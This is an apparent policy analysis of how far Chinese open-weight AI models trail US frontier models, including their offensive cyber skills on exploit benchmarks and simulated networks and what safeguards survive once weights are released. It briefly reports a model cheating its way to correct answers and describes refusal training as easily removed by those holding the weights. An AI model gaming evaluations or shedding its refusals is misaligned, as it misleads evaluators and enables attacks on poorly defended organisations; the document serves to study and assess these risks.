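A test is contaminated when its questions or answers were in the data used to train the model. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Contamination can be accidental, since contest problems and their solutions are widely available online and SWE-Bench Verified draws on faults that programmers have already fixed in public. A developer can also avoid the exact questions but train heavily on similar ones, which produces real skill, but narrower than the score suggests. Private tests largely prevent recall and make targeted practice harder. ARC-AGI-2's hidden set is only "semi-private", because a limited number of outside parties may have seen the tasks.

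Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported K3's results on 35 tests, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 counted 12 vision tests and 12 agent tests among the 35, but found none that covered serious mathematics, long documents or safety-relevant skills. The results support the claim that K3 is near the frontier in coding, but not that it matches frontier models in general ability. CAISI says it finalised its list of tests before it knew V4 Pro's scores, which rules out this kind of selection, though choosing the tests still involved judgement.

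The conditions of a test can change the score as much as the choice of model. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower, a larger gap than the one between GLM-5.2 and the best US models on the same tests. For tasks that use software tools, the score also depends on the scaffold, the program that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the output. CAISI thinks differences in scaffold, prompt and budget explain why its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

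Token budgets affect scores because models usually do better when they can reason for longer. CAISI allowed each model 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-Bench Verified and one million on PortBench. Output tokens count in full, new input at 23% and all input, including repeats, at 2%. An agent that writes 300,000 tokens, reads 200,000 new ones and processes 10 million input tokens in total, because it rereads its own history, uses 300,000 + 46,000 + 200,000 = 546,000 weighted tokens. It would exceed the budget on SWE-Bench Verified but use just over half of it on PortBench. Equal budgets are a fair way to measure efficiency, but they penalise a wordy model even if its owner could afford to let it run for longer.

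Kimi K3's performance depends heavily on long reasoning. According to Artificial Analysis, it scored 44 on the index at its highest effort setting and 30 at its lowest. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53 at its highest setting and 46 at its lowest. Astra at its lowest setting therefore outscored K3 at its highest, and it cost $0.82 per task compared with K3's $2.00.

### Criticisms of CAISI

CAISI is open to the objection that it belongs to a government competing with China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that the centre probably has its own political agenda. Its mandate gives some grounds for this. NIST, which houses CAISI, says the president's AI Action Plan directs the centre to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and calls it a key part of efforts to advance American leadership. It is less clear which result would serve that purpose, since a wide gap makes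 US policy look successful while a narrow one is a better argument for tighter controls.

CAISI does not appear to have set out to show China falling behind. It ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked its setup by reproducing one of the company's published scores. It tested GLM-5.2 with Z.ai's own prompt, which helped the model. It also published a shorter lag in July, about six months for GLM-5.2, than the eight months it had reported for V4 Pro in May.

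PortBench is harder to defend because outsiders cannot inspect it. They cannot tell whether its tasks suit American models, and CAISI had not yet published the detailed description it promised when it released the V4 Pro results. Only US developers could have seen the questions, because CAISI hosted the Chinese models itself and the tasks left its systems only when it tested US models. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on them. Other private tests reduce the worry, since ARC-AGI-2 comes from a separate organisation and Epoch AI's work on expert mathematics shows a similar weakness in K3.

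CAISI compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one US model, the small and cheap GPT-5.4 mini, because it excluded models that were much weaker on public tests or much more expensive per token. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. Artificial Analysis compared V4 Pro with the large US models and found a far bigger saving, at $0.04 per task in June compared with $0.99 for GPT-5.5. CAISI's method makes sense for comparing models of similar ability, since CAISI rates GPT-5.4 mini at 749 points and V4 Pro at 800. The result is of little use to a buyer deciding between V4 Pro and a flagship model. Neither comparison shows what a sanctioned state would pay to run V4 Pro on its own chips.

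The strongest criticism is that public leaderboards show a much smaller gap. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) listed V4 Pro at 52, two other open-weight models at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60. The Decoder noted that the gap between the two countries had stayed fairly steady on the Artificial Analysis index, whereas CAISI's chart showed it widening. scaling01 replies that agent work and short coding tasks make up 58% of the index, so it measures everyday usefulness better than general ability. Artificial Analysis has moved towards CAISI's approach. In September it doubled the weight of private tests to 40%, saying it wanted to prevent gaming, and later that month raised it to 45%.

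Epoch AI's results fall in between. Its index also uses a version of item response theory but draws on a different and larger collection of tests. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its scale, which is about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had been around three months in October 2025, so Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as widening slightly. The margins of error are wide. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored an estimated 151.6, with an interval from 148 to 159, which includes the central estimate of 158.2 for GPT-5.5.

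CAISI's estimate of the gap is probably the better guide for long or unfamiliar problems, where V4 Pro did worst. For ordinary office work and routine programming, users may notice a gap closer to the public index's two or three months.

### Results from the autumn of 2026

The gap on the public index narrowed sharply in October. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the model through its own service on 23 October, with launch figures that put it roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, second only to Opus 5.5 at 58. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. Willison called it the first time a model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had scored so high against the frontier. Before the weights were out, Maier (2026) warned in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that outsiders could not yet check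 Moonshot's figures on their own machines. Artificial Analysis had, however, tested the hosted version.

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training. The two models have the same number of parameters, so anyone with the hardware for K3 could run a model that scores 55 instead of 44 without buying more chips.

A month later, Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 of its index, which has harder tests. K3.1 Pro's score dropped from 55 to 46, and GLM-5.3's fell from at least 42 in September to 32, although neither model had changed. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, and a lag calculated from one version may not hold in the next. The November ranking also shows how much the open-weight frontier depends on one company. The second-placed model, Tencent's Hy4, scored 35, which is 11 points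 behind K3.1 Pro.

Private tests from the same months give mixed results. In September, GLM-5.3 scored 62.2% on AutomationBench-AA, a hidden set of office workflows, close to GPT-6 Astra's 68.5%. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that such models trailed by about seven months on the organization's test of visual reasoning about partly assembled IKEA furniture. Chinese models can evidently do well on questions they have not seen when the type of work is familiar.

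### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In its original form, the weaker model learns to match the stronger one's probabilities for every possible next token, which contain more information than the finished text. Customers of a closed model usually see only the text, but a company can still collect the model's answers to a large number of questions and train its own model to produce similar ones. It can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work, which scaling01 also counts as distillation.

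Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of training their models on the outputs of American ones on an industrial scale, using millions of exchanges, Axios reported. After Moonshot released K3, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of training it on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder. Fable 5 had been on sale for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, and Anthropic had switched it off for part of that time, so its outputs could have shaped the last stages of K3's training but hardly the whole model. Older Claude models had been available for much longer.

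Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has helped. scaling01 notes that Chinese laboratories' scores have risen faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, even though the Americans have more chips and better models to help with research. Distillation would explain that, but there are other possible explanations. Repeating an advance is easier than making it first, developers can train models to score well on popular tests, and the analysis looked only at the two fastest-rising Chinese companies. People also disagree about whether distillation is improper. The Decoder reports that American supporters of open weights increasingly regard it as legitimate.

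A White House memorandum of 23 April, quoted in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), says that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but seem comparable on selected tests. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on collected answers learns most about the kinds of questions that were asked, so it may do worse on others. K3's weak results in hard mathematics and cyber skills, alongside its strong general scores, fit this explanation.

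Lebovic argues that distilled models used to be worse than their sources but no longer consistently are. GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, beat that model on Lebovic's private set of security tests, whose answers are unpublished. A distilled model can surpass its source because developers then train it on tasks with checkable results, where it can learn from its own successes. The tests cover only one field, and Lebovic accepts that newer US models remain ahead, but they refute the idea that a distilled model must be worse than its source at everything. Uneven scores are weak evidence that distillation limits a model, since heavy training on popular types of task would produce the same pattern without any distillation.

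How Moonshot made a model matters little to a state that has already downloaded it and can test it on its own work. Distillation matters more for the models the state hopes to download next year. US companies could slow Chinese developers by detecting and closing the accounts that collect outputs from American models, but this would have little effect on the lag if the developers do not rely on those outputs.

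### What a lag in months tells a user

An eight-month lag means V4 Pro offered in April 2026 roughly what OpenAI's customers had been able to buy since August 2025. That is a large improvement for a government that could never open an OpenAI account. The lag matters less for routine work than for competing against someone who has the newer model.

The figure gives the age of the closed model that an open one has matched, not the time it will take to match today's best. In July, scaling01 estimated K3's lag at about five months but projected that Chinese models would need 11 months, with a plausible range of roughly nine to 14, to reach the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had introduced in April for a restricted group of users. The two numbers differ because Mythos Preview was far ahead of the models that K3 had caught up with. Measuring the lag against released models also leaves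 out whatever the US laboratories are using internally.

By CAISI's measure, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about fourteen times those of GPT-5, released eight months earlier. If progress speeds up, a constant lag in months means a growing gap in ability.

Small differences in accuracy per step become large differences on long tasks. If a job takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 60% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 36%. The effect is usually milder in practice because real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, but it helps explain how two models can perform almost equally on short questions and very differently on a day's work.

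K3's slowness is a further problem for a state with few chips. On a private test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis found that K3 took an average of 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5, and generated 120,000 tokens each time. At the 16.8 tokens per second that one user got from 16 H200s, generating that many tokens would take almost two hours. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter post *On Kimi K3*, judged that the model does better on benchmarks than in practice and expected it to lose most direct comparisons with the best closed models.

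Most of these tests are in English, so they are a weaker guide to how well the models work for users in Tehran or Moscow. CAISI's 2025 results for Kimi K2 Thinking suggest that the gap is larger in other languages. The model was half a point behind GPT-5 on an English test of general knowledge and 4.5 points behind on MMMLU, which covers 14 other languages. The two tests have different questions, so language may not be the only cause of the larger gap. MMMLU also includes Korean but neither Persian nor Russian.

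The published lags are also for the best open-weight model, which many users cannot run. On the November index, K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, scored 46. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, about a fifth of that size, scored 33, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, small enough for a good desktop computer, scored 20. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models for consumer hardware trail the frontier by a year or less. A security service with two H200 servers and a provincial office with one gaming PC would therefore face quite different lags, even if both downloaded their models on the same day.

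## How far they trail in cyber attack skills

Outsiders can measure a model's skill at breaking into computer systems better than any other ability that interests a military. A tester can build a flawed program or a small network, have a model attack it, and use software to check whether the attack succeeded. The tester can repeat this dozens of times without hurting anyone. Judging a model's advice on weapons takes experts, secrecy and sometimes a laboratory, none of which a simulated attack needs.

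These tests put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026 and about four months behind in September. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with the four-month-old Opus 4.6 in cyber skills, but only with the six-month-old GPT-5.2 overall. Even a lag of a few months can mean a very large difference in ability, because the leading closed models improved so quickly at hacking during the year.

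### Single tasks and cyber ranges

Some tests set a single, narrow task, such as finding a flaw in a program or building an exploit, code that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner does not allow. The model starts with most of what it needs. Other tests use a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. It starts with a foothold in the network and must work out a long series of steps, each of which depends on the ones before.

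Two tests recur in the 2026 evaluations. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed one of them, ExploitBench. It has 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. All the flaws were discovered after 2023. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the official fix, so it does not have to find the flaw. Software then runs the model's code and checks which of 16 capabilities it demonstrates. These range from reaching the faulty part of the program to arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run whatever code the attacker chooses. The score is the percentage of the 656 possible points (16 for each of 41 flaws) that the model earns, so a score of 25% means an average of four points per flaw.

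The other is a range called The Last Ones, built for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing body. It simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and a full attack takes 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete all of them.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in July

In CAISI's report of 8 July, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. CAISI also tested the models on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hard security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve hidden text. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of them, Opus 4.8 48%, Mythos Preview 66% and GPT-5.5 71%. In percentage points, GLM-5.2 was closer to the two Anthropic models than on ExploitBench, but further behind GPT-5.5.

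Later that month UK AISI published its first public estimate of the lag, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 single tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The easiest 18 tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, and the hardest eight require an expert with more than ten years in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

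The models did less well on The Last Ones, which each attempted ten times with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was never at the cyber frontier.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
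|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 single tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 single tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | None (below Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |

UK AISI summed this up as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. V4 Pro's result on the range falls outside the newer estimate, so that estimate describes the best open-weight model at a given time better than a typical one.

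The institute regards the range results as weaker evidence than the single-task results because it has only a few ranges. It also cannot tell why a model stalls. GLM-5.2 may have lacked the skill for step 12, or it may have lost track of a long task. The second explanation would fit Chinese models' poor results on long software tasks, and it would mean that better general training could improve their hacking without any training on hacking itself.

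The open-weight models are cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. A customer could buy about 70 runs with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, and the extra attempts would help with steps that V4 Pro sometimes completes, but not with steps beyond its ability. UK AISI also compared costs on single tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These prices are only a rough guide to what a state would spend if it hosted the model itself.

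### Kimi K3

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the strongest US models. On a test called The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5.

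K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven runs out of ten. Ten runs are too few to estimate K3's success rate precisely, and it could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is one in ten, someone who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Failed runs on the simulated network only used up tokens, but a failed attempt on a real network might alert its owner.

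The gap was wider on ExploitBench. K3 scored 32% by earning points for partial progress, but it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 on average. The 32% score overstates how much K3 would help a novice. K3 would still help an experienced hacking unit, because partial exploits can be useful to skilled people who know how to finish them.

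The security research company Irregular ran its own copies of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 through three sets of tests: bounded technical tasks, multi-stage attacks and open-ended research on real software. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was strongest on the bounded tasks and solved three that took several steps and a change of approach. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports strong results on bounded tasks, including some that involved several machines. Both evaluations fit the British finding that open-weight models come closest to the frontier on short tasks.

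### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, about two months after GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the new model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. KrASIA reports that the base model had not changed, yet Z.ai's figure for ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Because the base model is the same, a state with the hardware to run GLM-5.2 could also run its much more dangerous successor.

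Z.ai's own figures showed that GLM-5.3 was better at finding security flaws than at exploiting them. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm them, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, just ahead of the 83.8% that Z.ai reported for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, according to Baptista and Chen of Reuters. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 scored 78.0% and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that on ExploitGym, another test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247.

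In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that it trailed the leading US systems by about four months, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3.

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that both models could build complete exploits without human help. The Spanish-language Blog Donweb reports that, in this comparison, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). If the attempts were independent, a difference of six could easily be due to chance.

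Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if governments and customers come to distrust downloadable models. An October article on the news site Newsroom America contrasts Anthropic's warning with the position of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models and whose company sells the chips to run them. Anthropic also tested both models itself, and one of them is its own. But announcing that a free rival had nearly matched its restricted model from five months earlier is not an obvious way for Anthropic to protect its lead. CAISI's four-month estimate and Z.ai's own figures are also consistent with Anthropic's finding.

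In October, Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once. Irregular had never recorded a stronger result for an open-weight model, but GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar, though not identical, test. Irregular compares GLM-5.3's results to a progression it first observed in closed models with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3, which suggests that the lag on long attacks may be larger than CAISI's figure of four months.

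Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its test results for GLM-5.3 on 30 October. Four weeks earlier, it had concluded from tests of GLM-5.2 that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models to a limited extent. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 of 16 points on ExploitBench, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Opus 4.8. It reached the top of the benchmark's five tiers on eight of the 41 flaws, seven times with arbitrary code execution. Opus 4.8 reached that tier once and GLM-5.2 never did.

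The whole test would have cost about $679 at list prices, or roughly $85 for each of the eight top-tier results, and took about 74 hours to run. Any government could afford that. These figures also show that exploit-building can be done on the single server that all three sanctioned states could plausibly have, without a large data centre.

### Why the scores differ between testers

GLM-5.2 has at least five published scores on ExploitBench. The table converts all results to percentages.

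| Model | Developer's or public results | CAISI | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 21.4%, then 24% | 17.5%, then 21.0% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 32% (with UK AISI) | – |
| Opus 4.8 | – | 38.1% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.9% without hints, 34.4% with | 40.7% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | About 61% (best of three) | 3.8%, then 52.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 59.7% without hints, 61.9% with | 57.2% | – |

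The public results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview come from The Decoder, and the developer's figures for the GLM models come from Z.ai.

CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 appeared 15 days apart, and the later report does not explain the change. Chance could account for some of it. The first score has a margin of 0.9 points either way, and if the second has a similar one, the 2.6-point difference is about twice what random variation would typically produce. CAISI may also have changed its settings. It uses its own version of the benchmark, with an option called AutoNudge switched on, so its figures may not match anyone else's exactly.

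The Japanese tests show how much settings can affect a model's score. Z.ai's new model, GLM-5.3, first scored 0.61 of 16, far below its predecessor and low enough to suggest that it was harmless. The testers read the records and found that it had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any exploit it had built there earned nothing. Their program had also failed to pass most of the model's earlier reasoning back to it. After they changed three settings for how the program handled that reasoning, the score rose to 8.34.

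The number of attempts also affects the scores. The Japanese institute gave each model one attempt per task, while CAISI took the best of three for GLM-5.3. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, at least one of three attempts will succeed 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). The actual scores were closer, at about 9.8 points and 8.34. A hacking unit that has the model on its own server can retry as often as it likes and adjust the settings until they work. The highest credible score is therefore a better guide to what the unit could achieve than the one-attempt score, which better indicates how often a single try would work.

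The average also doesn't show which levels of the test a model's points came from. GLM-5.3 scored 52% in Japan, not far below Mythos Preview's 57% at CAISI. But in results that Anthropic published, Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws, three times as many as GLM-5.3. Part of that advantage comes from counting two versions of the test together, which gave Mythos Preview at least two attempts at each flaw. Even so, the comparison suggests that GLM-5.3 had caught up faster on the lower levels than at the top.

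Contamination affects cyber tests too. In a second set of tests, Irregular planted flaws in public software for the model to find. Code that GLM-5.3 recalled from its training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, Pogorelec writes, because a model that recalls the original code can spot the changes. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so it does not necessarily distort the gap between them. The flaws in ExploitBench are also public, and GLM-5.3 may have seen analyses or finished exploits for some of them in training. An attacker can still use recalled exploits against a target that has not installed an old patch, but recall does not help with a flaw nobody has found before.

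### How far the frontier moved

According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on many of the cyber benchmarks first used to compare them. This hid a large difference in their ability to build exploits until ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared. Z.ai's CyberGym figures may hide differences in the same way.

The pace is clearest on cyber ranges. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of UK AISI's attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. K3 had done it once by July. Judged only by whether a model could finish the range, the lag at that point was little more than three months.

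By then UK AISI was preparing harder ranges. On 1 December it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy simulates a hardened company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models did original security research and compromised the network without help in every run they completed. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in July, never compromised the network. Some test conditions favoured the models, since their outer safeguards were off, nobody defended the network and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute had intended.

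K3 failed nine times in ten on a range with a planted attack path and weak defences, so it would have almost no chance on Zero Energy. GLM-5.3 probably would not do much better, because it completed only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios. However, all the open-weight evaluations were done before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released, and GLM-5.3 showed how much two months of training can improve a model.

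### The relative gap and a fixed threshold

The harm a model can do depends on how well its targets are defended, which its lag in months behind rival models doesn't measure. A hospital with unpatched software is no safer from a weaker model just because a closed model could break into a much better-defended network.

Suppose that in April closed models become skilled enough to attack such a hospital, and that open-weight models lag by four months. The open-weight models will reach that level in August, even if the gap in ability widens in the meantime. The same test results can therefore support opposite headlines, one about Chinese models falling behind and another about dangerous skills spreading.

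In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that GLM-5.2 matters because it is good enough for attackers to use and no provider monitors its use, even though it was months behind the leading models when it appeared. Saxe says that no single task holds back most criminal and quasi-state hackers, and that a private AI agent could help them with many tasks at once. One person could supervise several agents through an attack with only occasional checks. The argument is plausible for attackers who are short of labour, but weaker for operations against well-defended targets, where the July tests suggest that GLM-5.2 would stall early.

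UK AISI treats the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models have a few months to repair their systems before similar skills become available without the same safeguards. The first such window ran from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to 25 August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders in Anthropic's restricted programme found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Someone must still write a repair for each flaw, and every owner of the software must install it.

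If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra's performance on Zero Energy in the first half of 2027. This is an extrapolation. UK AISI cautions that its July results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made, and a shortage of chips in China could delay progress. A writer at Lawfare, an American publication on security and law, nevertheless argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk, and put more effort into securing networks than into restricting models.

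The relative gap still matters when defenders have already used a newer model to patch their software. A sanctioned state with an older model would then do best against organisations that are slow to install patches, and worst against the military and intelligence targets it may want most.

### Ranges without defenders

None of the British range tests included active defenders. The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Its builders also deliberately included a path for attackers to find. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude from K3's single success only that it can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

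ExploitBench has a similar limit. It runs V8 on its own, while a real browser surrounds V8 with further protections. An exploit that takes full control in the test would not by itself take over a computer, as 日本時事新聞 notes in its report on the Japanese results.

These simplifications make every model look more dangerous than it would be in practice, so they cast more doubt on claims about a threshold than on estimates of the lag. They may also hide part of the gap, because failed attempts carry no penalty on a range. On a guarded network, a model that needs many attempts would be easier to catch than one that usually succeeds first time.

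Other choices lead testers to underestimate the open-weight models. UK AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of them and thinks it slightly understated their best performance. Hackers who depend on a model would do that tuning. Japan's institute adds that users can freely change an open-weight model's tools and instructions, so a failure under one set of conditions does not prove that the model lacks the skill.

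### What defenders gain

Network defenders can use the same weights. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach. eWeek reports that Z.ai has listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, which gives developers a chance to fix them before someone exploits them.

The security company Graphistry tested several models on 59 defensive challenges. GLM-5.2 solved 28, the best result for an open-weight model and level with some closed ones, according to eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. Claude Opus solved 35 when it worked through Graphistry's own software, so part of its lead may come from the tools. US companies don't serve sanctioned states, so GLM-5.2 may also be the best model available to defenders there for protecting their government's networks.

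Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly people act on the flaws that models find. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw on one useful machine, while a defender has to test each patch and install it everywhere without interrupting the business. Japan's institute proposes that companies use evaluation results to decide which patches to install first. If evaluations show that a model anyone can download can now exploit a known flaw, a company would check whether it runs the affected version of the software, whether outsiders can reach it and whether the patch is installed. The institute has not yet tested whether this would improve on the severity ratings and lists of exploited flaws that security teams already use.

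## What happens to safeguards when the weights are released

When Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August 2026, it gave up most of its means of preventing misuse. The only safeguards in the downloaded copies are the model's trained refusals, which anyone with the weights can change. In tests that year, the leading Chinese models also helped with a good deal of offensive cyber work even without being altered.

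### Which layers survive

The developer of a closed model can detect misuse, fix weak safeguards, decide who gets access and withdraw the model. UK AISI points out that releasing the weights permanently removes these options, because users can then run the model without the developer's service.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | On a self-hosted copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The weights themselves | Present at first, but the host can change it |
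| Input and output filters | Requests passing through the developer's service | Absent unless the host adds them |
| Account checks | Users needing an account | Absent |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer's logs and control of accounts | Absent |
| Later fixes | The developer running the only version in use | Effective only if the host installs them |
| Withdrawal | The developer holding all the copies | Impossible |

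Refusals survive the release of a model's weights because the developer trains them into the same weights that store its knowledge of grammar and chemistry. Copying the weights therefore copies the refusals too. However, nothing prevents someone with the weights from removing the refusals, and UK AISI describes refusal training as often easy for them to reverse.

Developers can publish their filters too, but they can't make anyone use them. The French company Mistral has released Shieldstral, which screens text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Organisations running GLM-5.2 have to manage access controls, logging and monitoring themselves, eWeek notes. A bank that hosts the model for its staff might well want a filter as well, but a hacking unit with its own copy has no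 reason to add any of these safeguards.

Account checks let a developer offer an ability to some customers and withhold it from others. Baptista and Chen describe Anthropic's Mythos as a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Z.ai tried something similar with GLM-5.3. Axios reported that the company at first gave access only to selected security partners, and Z.ai said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary, in contrast to the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

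Z.ai can keep checking the users of its own service, but anyone can use a downloaded copy. The two-week delay before release does not seem to have removed the model's cyber capabilities. Fasano and colleagues note that on 17 September, about three weeks after the release, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

Monitoring is most useful against misuse that no single request reveals, such as two hundred ordinary-looking questions about the same company's machines. Anthropic could document the hacking campaigns that Saxe mentions because the hackers were using its service. If they had run GLM-5.2 on their own hardware, Z.ai would have had no record of what they did.

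When a closed developer's filter misses a certain kind of request, the company can also fix it for every customer at once. Z.ai can publish corrected weights, but the old files still work. UK AISI counts this stability among the benefits of open-weight models, because a business can build on a model that the provider can't alter or discontinue. A sanctioned state benefits in the same way, since it never has to accept an update that makes the model more cautious.

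As a last resort, a developer can withdraw a closed model, and the withdrawal can be reversed. After Anthropic switched off its Mythos and Fable models in June, US officials allowed the Mythos models a limited return, eWeek reports. Hugging Face could delete its page for GLM-5.3, but that would not affect the tens of thousands of copies downloaded in the first week.

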